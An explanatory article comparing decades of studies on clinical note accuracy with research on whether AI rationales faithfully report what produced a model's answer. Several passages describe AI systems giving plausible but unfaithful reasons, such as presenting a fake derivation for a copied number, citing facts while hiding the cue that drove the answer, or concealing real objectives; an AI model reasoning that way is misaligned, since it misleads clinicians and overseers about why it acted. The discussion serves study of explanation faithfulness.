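# What studies of medical record accuracy teach about relying on AI explanations in high-stakes decisions

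## What are a clinical note and an AI rationale, and what would make either one accurate?

A clinical note is a clinician's written account of an encounter with a patient, signed and filed in the patient's record. An AI rationale is the reasons an AI system gives for an answer, such as a suggested diagnosis or test. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared notes with recordings or direct observation of the same encounters and found that notes omit much of what happened and include some things that did not happen. Research on whether AI rationales can be trusted is much newer. The older research may offer lessons for it, but only if notes and rationales are alike in relevant ways.

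### One visit and its note

Take an invented patient, a 54-year-old woman whose right calf has hurt for two days. Her clinician writes up the encounter in a common format called SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), which StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, credits to the physician Larry Weed. The note reads:

- **History:** Right calf pain for two days. Nine-hour flight last week. No injury.
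- **Review of systems:** No fever, chest pain or shortness of breath.
- **Physical examination:** Right calf swollen and tender. Lungs clear.
- **Assessment:** Possible deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg). Muscle strain less likely, given no injury.
- **Plan:** Ultrasound of the leg today.

The history and the review of systems record symptoms, which the patient reports. In the review of systems, the clinician asks about one body system after another to catch symptoms the patient did not bring up. The physical examination records signs, which the clinician finds. For example, calf pain is a symptom, while tenderness when the clinician presses on the calf is a sign. In the assessment, the clinician ranks the possible diagnoses and explains the ranking. The plan sets out what to do next.

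Nearly every line of this note is a claim about something that happened in the room. The exception is the assessment, "Muscle strain less likely, given no injury." It is partly a claim about why the clinician thought strain was less likely, which a video of the visit could not confirm.

Suppose the clinician never listened to the patient's chest, and the record software inserted "lungs clear" as part of its template text, or ready-made wording, for a normal examination. "Lungs clear" is then an unsupported statement, meaning one that a recording or an observer would not confirm. Suppose the patient also said that her mother once had a clot in the leg, which bears on her own risk, but the note doesn't mention it, which is an omission. Someone who reads only the note will not notice either problem.

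Some omissions from a clinical note are harmless. In *Clinical Documentation in the 21st Century*, a position paper of the American College of Physicians, Kuhn, Basch and colleagues (2015) say a note should be an accurate but brief synthesis, and they warn against turning it into a transcript. They also accept one-click templates, as long as the signed note accurately reflects what took place.

### Who relies on notes

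A clinical note reminds the clinician about the patient at the next appointment and informs colleagues who have never met the patient. *Effective record keeping*, a guide from Britain's Medical Defence Union (MDU), adds that the note may also serve as evidence if anyone later questions the care. According to Kuhn and colleagues, courts trust an unaltered record from the time of the events over the memory of either physician or patient. *Good medical practice*, the code of the UK doctors' regulator, the GMC, requires doctors to make records during the events or as soon as possible afterwards.

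Payers also read notes, and in the United States they have shaped what physicians write. Physicians once billed for a consultation largely by attesting to how difficult or long it was. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the documentation guidelines of 1995 and 1997 largely redefined the service as what the physician had documented, regardless of what the physician had done. Physicians began to write phrases such as "ten point review of systems was negative" to satisfy the rules.

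*Evaluation & Management Services*, the current guidance from CMS, which runs Medicare, bases the billing level of most visits on medical decision making or time, and the history and examination no longer affect it. But clinicians still write notes with billing in mind. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, a 2026 study, they described adding details to AI drafts about severity, counselling and the options discussed, for billing and for legal protection.

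Finally, quality auditors use notes for chart review, which means judging care from the written record alone. An auditor checking whether the clinic examines patients properly will find "lungs clear" and credit the clinic with examining the lungs.

### An AI recommendation for the same patient

Suppose the clinic also runs the case through an AI system. The input contains the facts in the note, plus the triage nurse's line "calf pain, ?clot". The system recommends a same-day ultrasound. Its rationale, which could pass for the clinician's own assessment, is that the patient has a swollen, tender calf and recently took a long flight, both of which raise the chance of a clot.

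Many language models produce a rationale by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. These steps can affect the answer because the model uses them as input when it produces the answer. Other systems produce the answer first and the reasons afterwards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one such design, in which a separate text generator learns from example explanations. The generator may become very good at writing explanations that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that its text matches what caused the answer. Other systems highlight the input words that supposedly mattered most, instead of writing sentences.

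Writing the reasons before the answer doesn't guarantee an accurate rationale either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm will typically work out the third side (13 cm) and add the three to get 30 cm. If the question also falsely states that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy that number as its answer and present steps that look like a derivation, without mentioning the false statement.

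Medical AI researchers often rely on these steps. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 papers on chain of thought by how much each relied on the steps as an account of the model's computation. In 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%), a central claim would fail if the steps were not a true account, compared with 217 of the full 1,000 (about 22%). Thirty-five papers is a small sample, and a language model did the initial sorting, though the team checked the medical papers further, both automatically and by hand.

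### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A reader of the clinician's assessment or the AI's rationale can ask whether the conclusion is right, whether the stated facts are true, and whether the stated reasons produced the conclusion. These questions are easy to confuse because a text that does well on one tends to look good on all three.

An AI's rationale can misdescribe how the system reached its recommendation even when the recommendation is right and the facts it cites are true. An ultrasound may well be right for this patient, her calf may be swollen, and she may have taken the flight. But perhaps the system recommended the ultrasound because the nurse wrote "?clot", and would do the same for anyone whose triage line contained that word. The advice would then be right for this patient but go wrong when a hurried nurse left the word out. A rationale can also be accurate when the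 decision is bad, as when a system sends the patient home because she is under 60 and gives her age as the reason.

Researchers call a rationale *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. For faithfulness, the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) requires a causal link between the rationale and the model's prediction.

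Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reasoned. They also argue that no one can judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since a reader who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

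An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers.

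Barez and colleagues consider a rationale faithful only if the answer depends on the stated steps and those steps leave out no critical cause. They do not require it to list every internal computation. They are less clear about whether the reasoning must also be sound. They call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but then include it among criteria that they consider jointly necessary. The under-60 example suggests that soundness should not be required. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so every such explanation would fail a strict pass-or-fail standard.

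*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers use "faithful" differently, to describe output that agrees with the user's input. This meaning concerns whether the stated facts are true. A summary can match its input perfectly and still reveal nothing about why a system chose an answer.

Studies of clinical notes have mostly checked the recorded facts. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 15 reports that compared medical records, patients' accounts or clinicians' own accounts with direct evidence of what the clinician did. Every report used a checklist of separate actions that a rater could mark yes or no, such as measuring blood pressure or asking about smoking. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) checked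 notes against transcripts of 49 encounters at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Methods like these can expose a false "lungs clear", but they cannot establish whether the lack of an injury is really why the clinician decided against diagnosing a muscle strain.

The main worry with an AI rationale is whether the facts it cites drove the answer. The facts themselves are usually in the input, where a reader can check them. So even a carefully measured error rate for clinical notes doesn't estimate how often AI rationales are unfaithful. An AI scribe, software that listens to an encounter and drafts the note, is an exception because its draft is itself a note and can get facts wrong like any other.

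Some researchers doubt that faithfulness matters so much, because an unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor verify a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues describe this view with the example of a model that copies a correct diagnosis from a similar case in its training data but gives a textbook explanation for it. The explanation seems to help with this patient, because the doctor can check the facts and the conclusion. But the doctor can't tell from it that the model might be wrong about the next patient, who may resemble the training case only on the surface.

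### Counting the errors in notes

To measure the accuracy of notes, researchers pick an action, such as listening to the lungs, and sort encounters by whether the clinician did it and whether the note records it. They establish what the clinician did from a reference standard, such as a recording. Dickinson, Hrisos and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical considerations in a systematic review of proxy measures of clinical behaviour*, set out the four possible results as follows, with wording adapted to notes.

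| | Done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | a (correct entry) | b (unsupported statement) |
| **Not recorded** | c (omission) | d (correct silence) |

Three statistics come out of this table.

- **Sensitivity** = a / (a + c). Of the times the clinician did it, how often does the note record it?
- **Specificity** = d / (b + d). Of the times the clinician did not do it, how often does the note rightly leave it out?
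- **Positive predictive value** = a / (a + b). Of the times the note records it, how often did the clinician do it?

Some studies of medical records use other names for sensitivity and positive predictive value. *Data from national health registers as endpoints for the Tromsø Study*, for instance, calls them "completeness" and "correctness", respectively.

Suppose clinicians listened to the lungs in 40 of 100 encounters and recorded the exam in 36 of those 40. Suppose also that template text put "lungs clear" into 18 of the other 60 notes. Then a = 36, b = 18, c = 4 and d = 42. Sensitivity is 36/40, or 90%. Specificity is 42/60, or 70%. Positive predictive value is 36/54, or about 67%, so about one in three "lungs clear" entries is unsupported.

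Positive predictive value depends on how common the action is. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but clinicians listen to the lungs in 80 of 100 encounters, there are 72 correct entries and only 6 unsupported ones, and positive predictive value rises to 92%. It rises because there are fewer encounters in which the template can record an exam that didn't happen, not because note-keeping has improved.

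Simpler measures can mislead badly. Several of the studies that Dickinson and colleagues examined compared only how often clinicians performed an action with how often the notes recorded it. Both rates can be 50% even when every note is wrong, if the notes record the action in exactly the encounters where it did not happen (a = d = 0, b = c = 50). The share of encounters where the note matches what happened, (a + d) out of the total, can be high even when the notes never record the action. If clinicians give seat-belt advice in 5 encounters out of 100 and never write it down, that share is 95%, but sensitivity is zero. Dickinson and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to pool unlike actions into one figure, since notes may capture one action well and another hardly at all.

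The table's accuracy depends on its reference standard. Hrisos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had correctly recorded blood pressure but the audio tape contained no sign of the measurement. Clinicians can examine a patient without speaking, so cell b will contain some true entries that the recording missed. "Unsupported" is therefore a safer word for entries in that cell than "false".

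We can draw a similar table for an AI rationale by replacing "done" with "influenced the answer" and "recorded" with "cited". The flight would belong in cell b if the rationale cites it but it made no difference to the answer. The nurse's "?clot" would belong in cell c if it influenced the answer but the rationale omits it. The comparison is rough because influence is a matter of degree, and because no tape shows what caused the answer, so someone has to find the causes by experiment.

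### Why compare the two, and where they first differ

Clinical notes and AI rationales are worth comparing because in both cases the party being judged writes the text, and many readers did not see the event it describes. The payer who reads a note was not in the examination room, and the clinician who reads an AI's rationale did not see the computation. Both may be tempted to treat a fluent account as evidence of what it describes.

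An AI's reasons are much easier to test than a clinician's, because an auditor can change the input and run the case again. A visit happens only once, so nobody can check whether the clinician would still have ordered the ultrasound if the patient hadn't flown. With an AI system, the auditor can delete the flight and see whether the answer changes (a removal test), or add a cue like "?clot" and see whether the rationale mentions it (a hint test). The results still need interpretation, since the answer might stay the same without the flight because the swollen calf was enough on its own. But these tests are experiments on the reasons themselves, and research on notes has nothing comparable. Barez and colleagues add that researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internal activity, whereas law and morality forbid arbitrary inspection of a person's thoughts.

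Other differences favour the clinician, who has a professional duty to keep accurate records, can lose her licence, and remembers the encounter. A colleague can ask whether she listened to the lungs and check her answer against other evidence. Barez and colleagues cite this kind of cross-checking as one reason to hold AI rationales to a stricter standard than human ones. Another reason is that training can, by design or by accident, produce a model whose rationales leave out its real objectives.

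Still, a clinician's memory is better evidence of what she did than of why she did it. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. The clinician may sincerely believe that the flight made her think of a clot, when it was actually the nurse's note she had read on the way in.

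## How closely do physicians' notes match what happened in the visit?

Since 1975, researchers have compared notes from children's clinics, family practices, emergency departments and surgical wards with tapes, observers' checklists and reports from actors posing as patients. The notes usually contained the main complaint and the tests the clinician ordered, but often left out advice the clinician gave and concerns the patient raised. Many also listed routine questions and examinations that researchers could not confirm from recordings or observers.

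### Tapes and observers, 1975 to 1998

The earliest of the 15 reports that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed dates from 1975. In that study, Zuckerman, Starfield and colleagues taped 51 visits to the three staff paediatricians of a university medical centre that served an inner-city population, and compared the tapes with the records on 15 items. The records included every diagnosis the paediatricians stated on tape (a sensitivity of 100%) but none of their discussions of drug side effects (0%). The median sensitivity across the items was 83%.

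Specificity for diagnosis was 9%, meaning that when nobody on the tape mentioned a diagnosis, the record nearly always contained one. The paediatricians had probably reached a diagnosis and written it down without telling the family. As Hrisos and colleagues point out, the tape was a valid test of what the doctors communicated, which the study set out to measure. It could not reliably show whether they had made a diagnosis, so the low specificity is weak evidence of fabrication.

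Romm and Putnam (1981), in *The Validity of the Medical Record*, compared records with verbatim transcripts of outpatient visits. Of the units of information that appeared in either source, 59% were in the record. The record included 92% of the units about the chief complaint and 71% of those about the present illness, but only 29% of those about other medical history. In the invented visit for calf pain, the mother's old blood clot would count as other medical history.

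The 59% figure is generous because the total includes anything found only in the record. Suppose there are 100 units, 41 of them only in the transcript, and 10 of the 59 in the record were never mentioned during the visit. Then the patient and physician exchanged 90 units, and the record captured 49 of them, or 54%. Romm and Putnam suggested that incomplete recording might partly explain why quality studies so often found physicians skipping recommended care. Physicians may have provided some of that care without recording it.

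The largest comparison by far is *How Valid Are Medical Records and Patient Questionnaires for Physician Profiling* (Stange, Zyzanski and colleagues, 1998). Research nurses sat in on visits by 4,454 patients to 138 family physicians in Ohio and marked which of 79 services they saw. According to Hrisos and colleagues, the record's sensitivity ranged from 8% for advice about diet to 92% for laboratory tests, with a median of 60%. Median specificity was 90%. The records therefore often omitted services the nurses had seen, but seldom included services they had not seen.

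General practitioners in Nottinghamshire showed much the same pattern in a 1994 study by Wilson and McDonald. Of the taped consultations that included a discussion of smoking, 31% had an entry about it in the record. The figure was 29% for alcohol and 83% for blood pressure. One likely reason for the gap is that a test or measurement produces a number that has to be recorded, while a doctor can give advice without writing anything down.

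Clinicians' memories may be more accurate than their notes, at least within minutes of a visit. In 1988 Gerbert, Stone and colleagues filmed 197 visits by patients with chronic lung disease and checked which of four kinds of drug treatment the physicians prescribed. Physicians interviewed straight after the visit gave answers that disagreed with the film 13% of the time, compared with 21% for the records and 24% for the patients. But four drug items are a narrow test, and a prescription is easier for physicians to remember than what they asked about the patient's sleep.

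Hrisos and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that outpatient records are not a valid general measure of what clinicians do. Records underestimate counselling in particular and are more accurate for physical examinations, drug doses and laboratory tests. The evidence was limited, since the 15 reports came from only 11 studies and only four used appropriate statistics to compare the measures. The search stopped in August 2004, so the review covers none of the later work on electronic notes.

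### Actors with a fixed script

Real patients come with different problems, so it is hard to say what a good visit should have contained. Some researchers therefore use unannounced standardized patients, trained actors who pose as ordinary patients and report what the clinician did. The researchers write the case, so they know in advance which questions and tests it calls for.

Luck, Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, used this method with 20 randomly selected physicians, some still in training. The actors made 160 visits to two clinics, posing as patients with low back pain, diabetes, chronic lung disease or coronary artery disease. Hrisos and colleagues report that the records had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 81% for necessary care, meaning that they omitted 30% of the necessary things the physicians did and listed as done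 19% of the necessary things the physicians did not do.

Researchers later found false entries for 6.4% of the items they measured across 160 such visits at two veterans' medical centres. False entries were more common for the physical examination and diagnosis than for the history and treatment. The false positive rate for individual physicians ranged from 9.8% to 39.7%.

The overall rate of 6.4% is lower than even the best physician's rate, probably because the denominators differ. The 6.4% is a share of all items, including those the physician performed, which cannot be falsely recorded as done. The individual rates are presumably shares of only the items the physician did not perform. If physicians perform two thirds of the items and their records falsely credit them with 19% of the rest, false entries make up about 6% of all items. A reader who saw only the 6.4% would trust the records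 much more than one who saw only the 19%.

The researchers doubted that most of these physicians regularly falsified records on purpose, but they could not rule out that some entries were intentionally false.

All of this depends on the actors' accuracy. Luck and Peabody (2002), in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, checked it by hiding recorders on 40 actors who visited four clinics in California. The actors filled in their checklists right after the visit, and a trained record reviewer scored the transcripts separately. The checklists and the transcript scores agreed on 91% of 1,258 items.

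In about two thirds of the disagreements, the actor credited the physician with something that was not in the transcript. Luck and Peabody attribute this to having told the actors to give the physician the benefit of the doubt. If an actor wrongly reports that the physician asked about alcohol, a note that doesn't mention alcohol is counted as having an omission, and a note that falsely says the physician asked is counted as correct. Studies that rely on actors' checklists may therefore overstate omissions and understate unsupported statements.

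The validation has two other weaknesses. It left out 287 examination items because nobody could verify them from sound alone, so it provides the least evidence about the physical examination, where false entries were relatively common. The physicians also reported spotting the actor in 27 of the 40 visits, compared with only about 3% of visits in the study of 20 physicians. A physician who has spotted the actor may be more careful than usual, though this matters less for whether the actor's account matches the recording.

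In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues had eight actors play four patient cases and secretly record their visits to 36 physicians. The researchers compared the recordings with 105 notes and found 636 errors. The notes left out 455 findings and reported 181 that had not occurred, an average of about four omissions and nearly two unsupported statements per note. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error.

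US payers sort visits into levels and pay more for the higher ones. Weiner and colleagues also judged the level of each visit, first from the note and then from the recording. The note justified a higher level than the recording in 21 cases and a lower one in 4. Level 4 was justified by 40 notes but only 23 recordings, so the notes inflated the number of level 4 visits by 74%.

The notes left out far more than they added but still overstated the visit, most likely because the additions counted towards the billing level and most of the omissions did not. This suggests that the errors were not just carelessness, since careless errors would lower the level about as often as they raised it. It doesn't prove that anyone meant to overcharge, because software that fills in a normal examination would have the same effect even if the physician never thought about billing.

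### What observers saw in two emergency departments

Most of the earlier studies checked whether what happened in the visit appeared in the note. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) instead checked how much of the note they could confirm. They chose the review of systems and the physical examination because software often fills in both.

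Between 2016 and 2018, observers shadowed emergency medicine residents, who are licensed physicians still training in their specialty, at two teaching hospitals. Two audio recorders in the room captured the residents' questions, and the observers ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist as they saw it. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates. The researchers had picked these ten from 28 applicants and trained them, and all ten had scored above 97% on a video test. The residents thought they were in a time-and-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients. The published results cover nine residents and 180 encounters.

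The researchers scored each note by body system, such as the respiratory or digestive system. They resolved doubtful cases in the physicians' favour. If a symptom could belong to more than one system, they sorted it to maximise the number of systems discussed and minimise the number documented. They also ignored examination entries that an observer could not check, such as "Respirations unlabored", which a physician can judge at a glance. They counted entries such as "Lungs clear to auscultation", because an observer can see whether the physician used a stethoscope.

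Physicians typically documented reviewing all 14 systems, but the recordings typically supported five. Altogether, the researchers confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%.

One phrase had a large effect on this figure. In 97 of the 177 notes with a usable review of systems, the physician had written "all other systems negative" or something equivalent, which the researchers took as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Physicians may have meant something looser, perhaps that the patient had mentioned nothing else. Counting only the systems that the notes named raises the confirmed share to 54.2% (707 of 1,304). The strict reading of the phrase therefore explains part of the problem, but nearly half of the named systems still lacked support. Physicians who used the phrase were also not much more thorough in the interview, discussing a median of five systems, compared with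 four for physicians who listed every system directly.

The researchers confirmed 760 of 1,429 checkable physical examination entries, or 53.2%. Their scoring was somewhat lenient because they scored by body system, so a note describing three abdominal findings would get full credit if the observer saw the physician do any one abdominal manoeuvre.

Human scribes, who write the note while the physician works, made no clear difference to how much of the note the researchers could confirm. They confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems and 53.6% of the examination when a scribe helped, compared with 40.1% and 52.8% when no scribe did. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and the scribes were all at one hospital, where they helped with 88 of the 90 notes. The comparison is therefore effectively between two hospitals, and any other difference between them could have hidden an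 effect of the scribes.

Berdahl and colleagues then asked whether the unsupported examinations mattered. Among patients with one of three kinds of complaint, they counted how many documented examinations lacked support for each of three body regions.

| Patient's complaint | Ear, nose and throat examination unsupported | Heart and lung examination unsupported | Abdominal or genitourinary examination unsupported |
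|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

When notes for patients with stomach pain described an examination of the abdomen, the physician had nearly always done it, but when they described an examination of the ears, nose and throat, the physician usually had not. Summed across the table, 7 of 101 documented examinations of the region the patient complained about lacked support (7%), compared with 75 of 155 documented examinations of other regions (48%).

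This is the most reassuring result in the literature on notes, and it changes how to read headline figures such as the 53% confirmation rate. That rate covers both examinations the physician needed and others she probably had little reason to do, all recorded in the same confident tone. A note that she examined a painful abdomen is therefore probably more reliable than the 53% figure suggests.

These results call for caution because some of the groups are very small and nobody had validated this way of measuring relevance. Observers may also be more likely to miss a quick look down the throat than a careful examination of the abdomen. And the patient's complaint is only an initial guide to which parts of the examination matter. A heart attack can cause pain in the upper abdomen, yet 8 of the 45 heart and lung examinations documented for patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints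 lacked support. A physician who sees the patient the next week for a new problem may need findings from the part of the earlier examination that never took place.

The university's own publicity was less careful than the study, with a UCLA Health headline, *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, that extends the result to notes as a whole. The researchers scored only the two sections they thought most prone to error, and did not score the assessment or the plan.

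### Clinic visits and ward rounds on video

In the 2024 Veterans Affairs study, *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, fewer notes passed the check for including an issue when the patient raised it than when the clinician did. Eleven clinicians wrote the 49 notes. For psychosocial issues, such as stress at home, 45 notes passed when the clinician raised the issue, but only 22 passed when the patient did. For biomedical issues, the counts were 24 and 15.

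The paper's table shows that most notes left out something the patient had brought up. That is a serious problem, but it does not support the paper's conclusion that fewer than half of the issues patients raised made it into the notes. The table counts notes rather than issues, and the reviewers marked a note as lacking if it left out one or more aspects of the encounter. A note that covered four of a patient's five concerns could therefore fail just like a note that covered none.

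On accuracy, 31 notes matched the transcript for issues the patient had raised and 21 for issues the clinician had raised. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not verify. The team filmed the visits but transcribed only the sound, so a silent examination would look unverifiable, as would a test result that the clinician read off the screen without saying it aloud. The team says it counted only information that it expected to find in a transcript, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it. The reviewers don't seem to have been alarmed, since they rated the notes' accuracy at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

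On surgical ward rounds, the doctor who makes the decisions often doesn't write the note. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 bedside encounters at two South Australian hospitals, where a senior surgeon typically led the round and an intern, a doctor in the first year after medical school, wrote the note. The researchers split the conversations into discussion points. A senior clinician rated each point's importance, and other clinicians reviewed the ratings. A point, such as a change of diet or a booking for surgery, counted as "major" if omitting it from the note would be likely to delay discharge or seriously affect the patient's progress.

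The notes correctly recorded 832 of 1,230 major points (67.6%), contradicted 50 (4.1%) and omitted 348 (28.3%). The 32.4% that the paper's abstract reports as omitted includes the contradicted points. The notes correctly recorded 55.0% of minor points.

The contradictions are rarer than the omissions but more worrying, because a reader has no reason to suspect them. In one encounter, the surgeon suggested removing a urinary catheter, but the note said to leave it in. In another, the team agreed to refer the patient for a procedure on Monday, but the note said Wednesday. A third patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note said she denied nausea. In a fourth case, someone gave the previous day's output from a stomach tube as 100 mL, but the note listed 600 mL. That note could conceivably be correct, if the intern took the number from a chart. The method can detect a conflict between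 the note and the conversation but can't show which was right.

Accuracy on major points varied greatly by intern, from 35.5% for one to 88.9% for another. Time since starting the internship, time on the surgical rotation, and the seniority of the surgeon leading the round did not explain the difference. Some of the spread must be chance, since the interns documented a median of only seven rounds each, but accuracy was still strongly associated with the individual intern in the statistical model.

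### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These percentages are shares of different things, so we cannot conclude from them that surgical interns in 2025 (67.6%) keep better notes than emergency physicians did in 2016 to 2018 (38.5%), or that notes have improved a little since 1981 (59%).

| Study | Compared notes with | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romm and Putnam | Transcripts | 59% in the record | Information in the transcript or the record |
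| Stange and colleagues | Nurses' observations | 8% to 92% in the record | Times the nurse saw a given service |
| Luck and colleagues | Actors' reports | 70% in the record | Necessary actions the physician performed |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Audio and observers | 38.5% and 53.2% confirmed | Body systems listed in the note |
| Weiner and colleagues | Hidden audio | 90% with an error | Notes |
| *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* | Transcripts | 43% accurate on issues the clinician raised | Notes |
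| Treloar and colleagues | Video | 67.6% recorded correctly | Major points discussed |

Suppose two physicians each ask about five body systems. The first signs a note that lists 14 systems, including those five, and the second records only one of the five. A study like Berdahl's, which measures how much of the note an observer can confirm, would score the first physician at 36% and the second at 100%. A study like Stange's, which measures how much of what the physician asked appears in the note, would score the first at 100% and the second at 20%.

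The share of notes with at least one error is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many items the researchers check. If they check 30 items per note and each has a 7.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 90% of the notes will contain an error, even though more than 92% of the items are right. If they check only ten items per note, with the same chance of error, about 54% of the notes will contain one.

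Whether notes seem to say too much or too little also depends on which items are checked. Checklists of recommended care mostly expose omissions. In three reports reviewed by Hrisos and colleagues, clinicians scored 65.6%, 54.0% and 45.8% on the checklist when judged from their records, but 76.2%, 68.0% and 61.7% when judged by actors. A payer or hospital that relied on the records would have underrated these clinicians. Checks of the review of systems and the physical examination mostly expose overstatement, and anyone who judged Berdahl's residents by those two sections would have overrated their thoroughness. Both faults can occur in the same note. A clinician may spend five minutes persuading a patient to stop smoking, then sign a note that omits the conversation but describes a normal ear examination that was never done.

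### What the recordings and observers missed

Sound recordings are poor evidence of what people do with their hands or eyes, or of what they leave unsaid. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), primary care clinicians described learning this when they began using AI scribes. Patients would point and say that it hurt "over here", and the clinicians had to name the spot aloud so the scribe would record it. One clinician discussed weight loss and nutrition with a patient who had metastatic cancer. Both knew about the cancer, so neither mentioned it, and the scribe's draft note left it out. A researcher who had only the recording would count a note's mention of the cancer, or of a spot that was pointed to but never named, as unsupported.

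Audio recordings can leave out a lot when the task is visual. In an experiment with simulated medication histories, reported in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), software recorded the strength and form of drugs correctly 97% of the time when it had video and 28% of the time when it had only audio. Much of that information was presumably on the packaging, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary conversation.

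Video also misses some of what happens in a visit. In a 1986 study of visits for chronic lung disease, which Hrisos and colleagues describe, video captured a median of 48% of the content the researchers wanted to measure, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the action. A camera in the corner may not show where the physician's hands are.

Missing evidence of this kind makes notes look less accurate than they are, but it affects some results more than others. Physicians generally have to ask about fevers aloud, so the low figure for the review of systems in Berdahl and colleagues is harder to attribute to missing evidence than the figure for the examination. A physician might still have found an answer in the triage nurse's notes or asked a question when no observer was in the room, and the researchers acknowledge that they missed some interactions. Such gaps seem unlikely to account for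 most of the difference between 14 systems and five.

Most of the observers for the examination were not physicians, and they may have overlooked manoeuvres that a physician would recognize. In the 53 encounters where two observers watched the same examination, they agreed 96.8% of the time. That rules out much random error, but both observers could still have missed the same thing, such as a physician checking a patient's eye movements while chatting.

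People tend to behave better when they know someone is watching, which would make notes look more accurate than they normally are. In the study by Treloar and colleagues, staff could see the camera, and the researchers reasonably suspect that unobserved notes are worse. The physicians in Berdahl's study knew that someone was watching and timing their examinations, but not that anyone would check their notes. If being watched led them to examine patients more fully than usual, observers would have confirmed more of the routine text. Hidden recorders avoid most of this problem, as long as the physician doesn't realize that the patient is an actor.

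The studies also included few physicians. Berdahl's 180 encounters involved only nine, and notes by the same physician tend to share habits and templates, so they provide much less information than 180 unrelated notes would. The early paediatric study had three physicians and the Veterans Affairs study had 11. Since individual accuracy can vary as widely as it did among the Australian interns, another nine or 11 clinicians could produce quite different averages. Berdahl's physicians behaved similarly at both hospitals, which suggests that the results reflect more than the habits of one emergency department. However, both departments belonged to the same training programme, so the physicians may have learned the same habits.

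Finally, physicians have some say over whether their notes are included in such a study. Berdahl's team observed 12 physicians in 240 encounters. When the researchers revealed that they had been checking the notes, three physicians withdrew over privacy concerns, removing a quarter of the data. Their notes may have been better or worse than those of the other nine, but physicians with embarrassing notes have more reason to withdraw.

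## What puts false and missing statements into notes?

Clinicians now type only a minority of the text in their notes. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) found in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* that staff at Oregon Health & Science University typed an average of 29.4% of an outpatient note in 2018 and copied 14.7%. Templates supplied the other 55.9%. Physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36% from elsewhere in the record, such as from laboratory results, according to the American Medical Association article *Copy, paste, repeat*. When software or an earlier author supplies a sentence, it can be false even though nobody decided to write anything false.

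### Template text

Templates often fill in a normal examination, and the clinician has to change anything that was abnormal or that she did not examine. If she changes nothing, the note contains a full set of normal findings, whereas a paper note would have a gap where she wrote nothing.

*Comparison of accuracy of physical examination findings in initial progress notes* (Yadav, Kazanji and colleagues, 2017) compared paper and electronic notes at a Michigan hospital that switched to electronic notes in July 2012. The researchers reviewed 500 notes for patients with conditions whose physical signs persist. Fierce Healthcare lists the five conditions: a permanently irregular heartbeat, a narrowed aortic valve, a breathing tube, an amputated leg, and a stroke that had weakened one side of the body. The researchers could check the notes without recordings of the examinations because they knew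 what any examination should have found. If a patient had a narrowed valve, for example, a note of normal heart sounds was inaccurate, and a note that didn't mention the murmur had an omission.

| Expected finding | Paper notes | Electronic notes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded correctly | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Recorded inaccurately | 4.4% | 24.4% |
| Omitted | 41.2% | 17.6% |

(The published electronic figures add up to slightly more than 100%.)

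The electronic notes were correct about as often as the paper ones, but they had far fewer omissions and far more false statements. That makes them worse for readers who trust what they read, because about 29% of the electronic notes that described the finding were wrong, compared with about 7% of the paper ones. A reader who sees that a note doesn't mention the heart can listen to it herself, but she has no reason to if the note falsely reports normal heart sounds.

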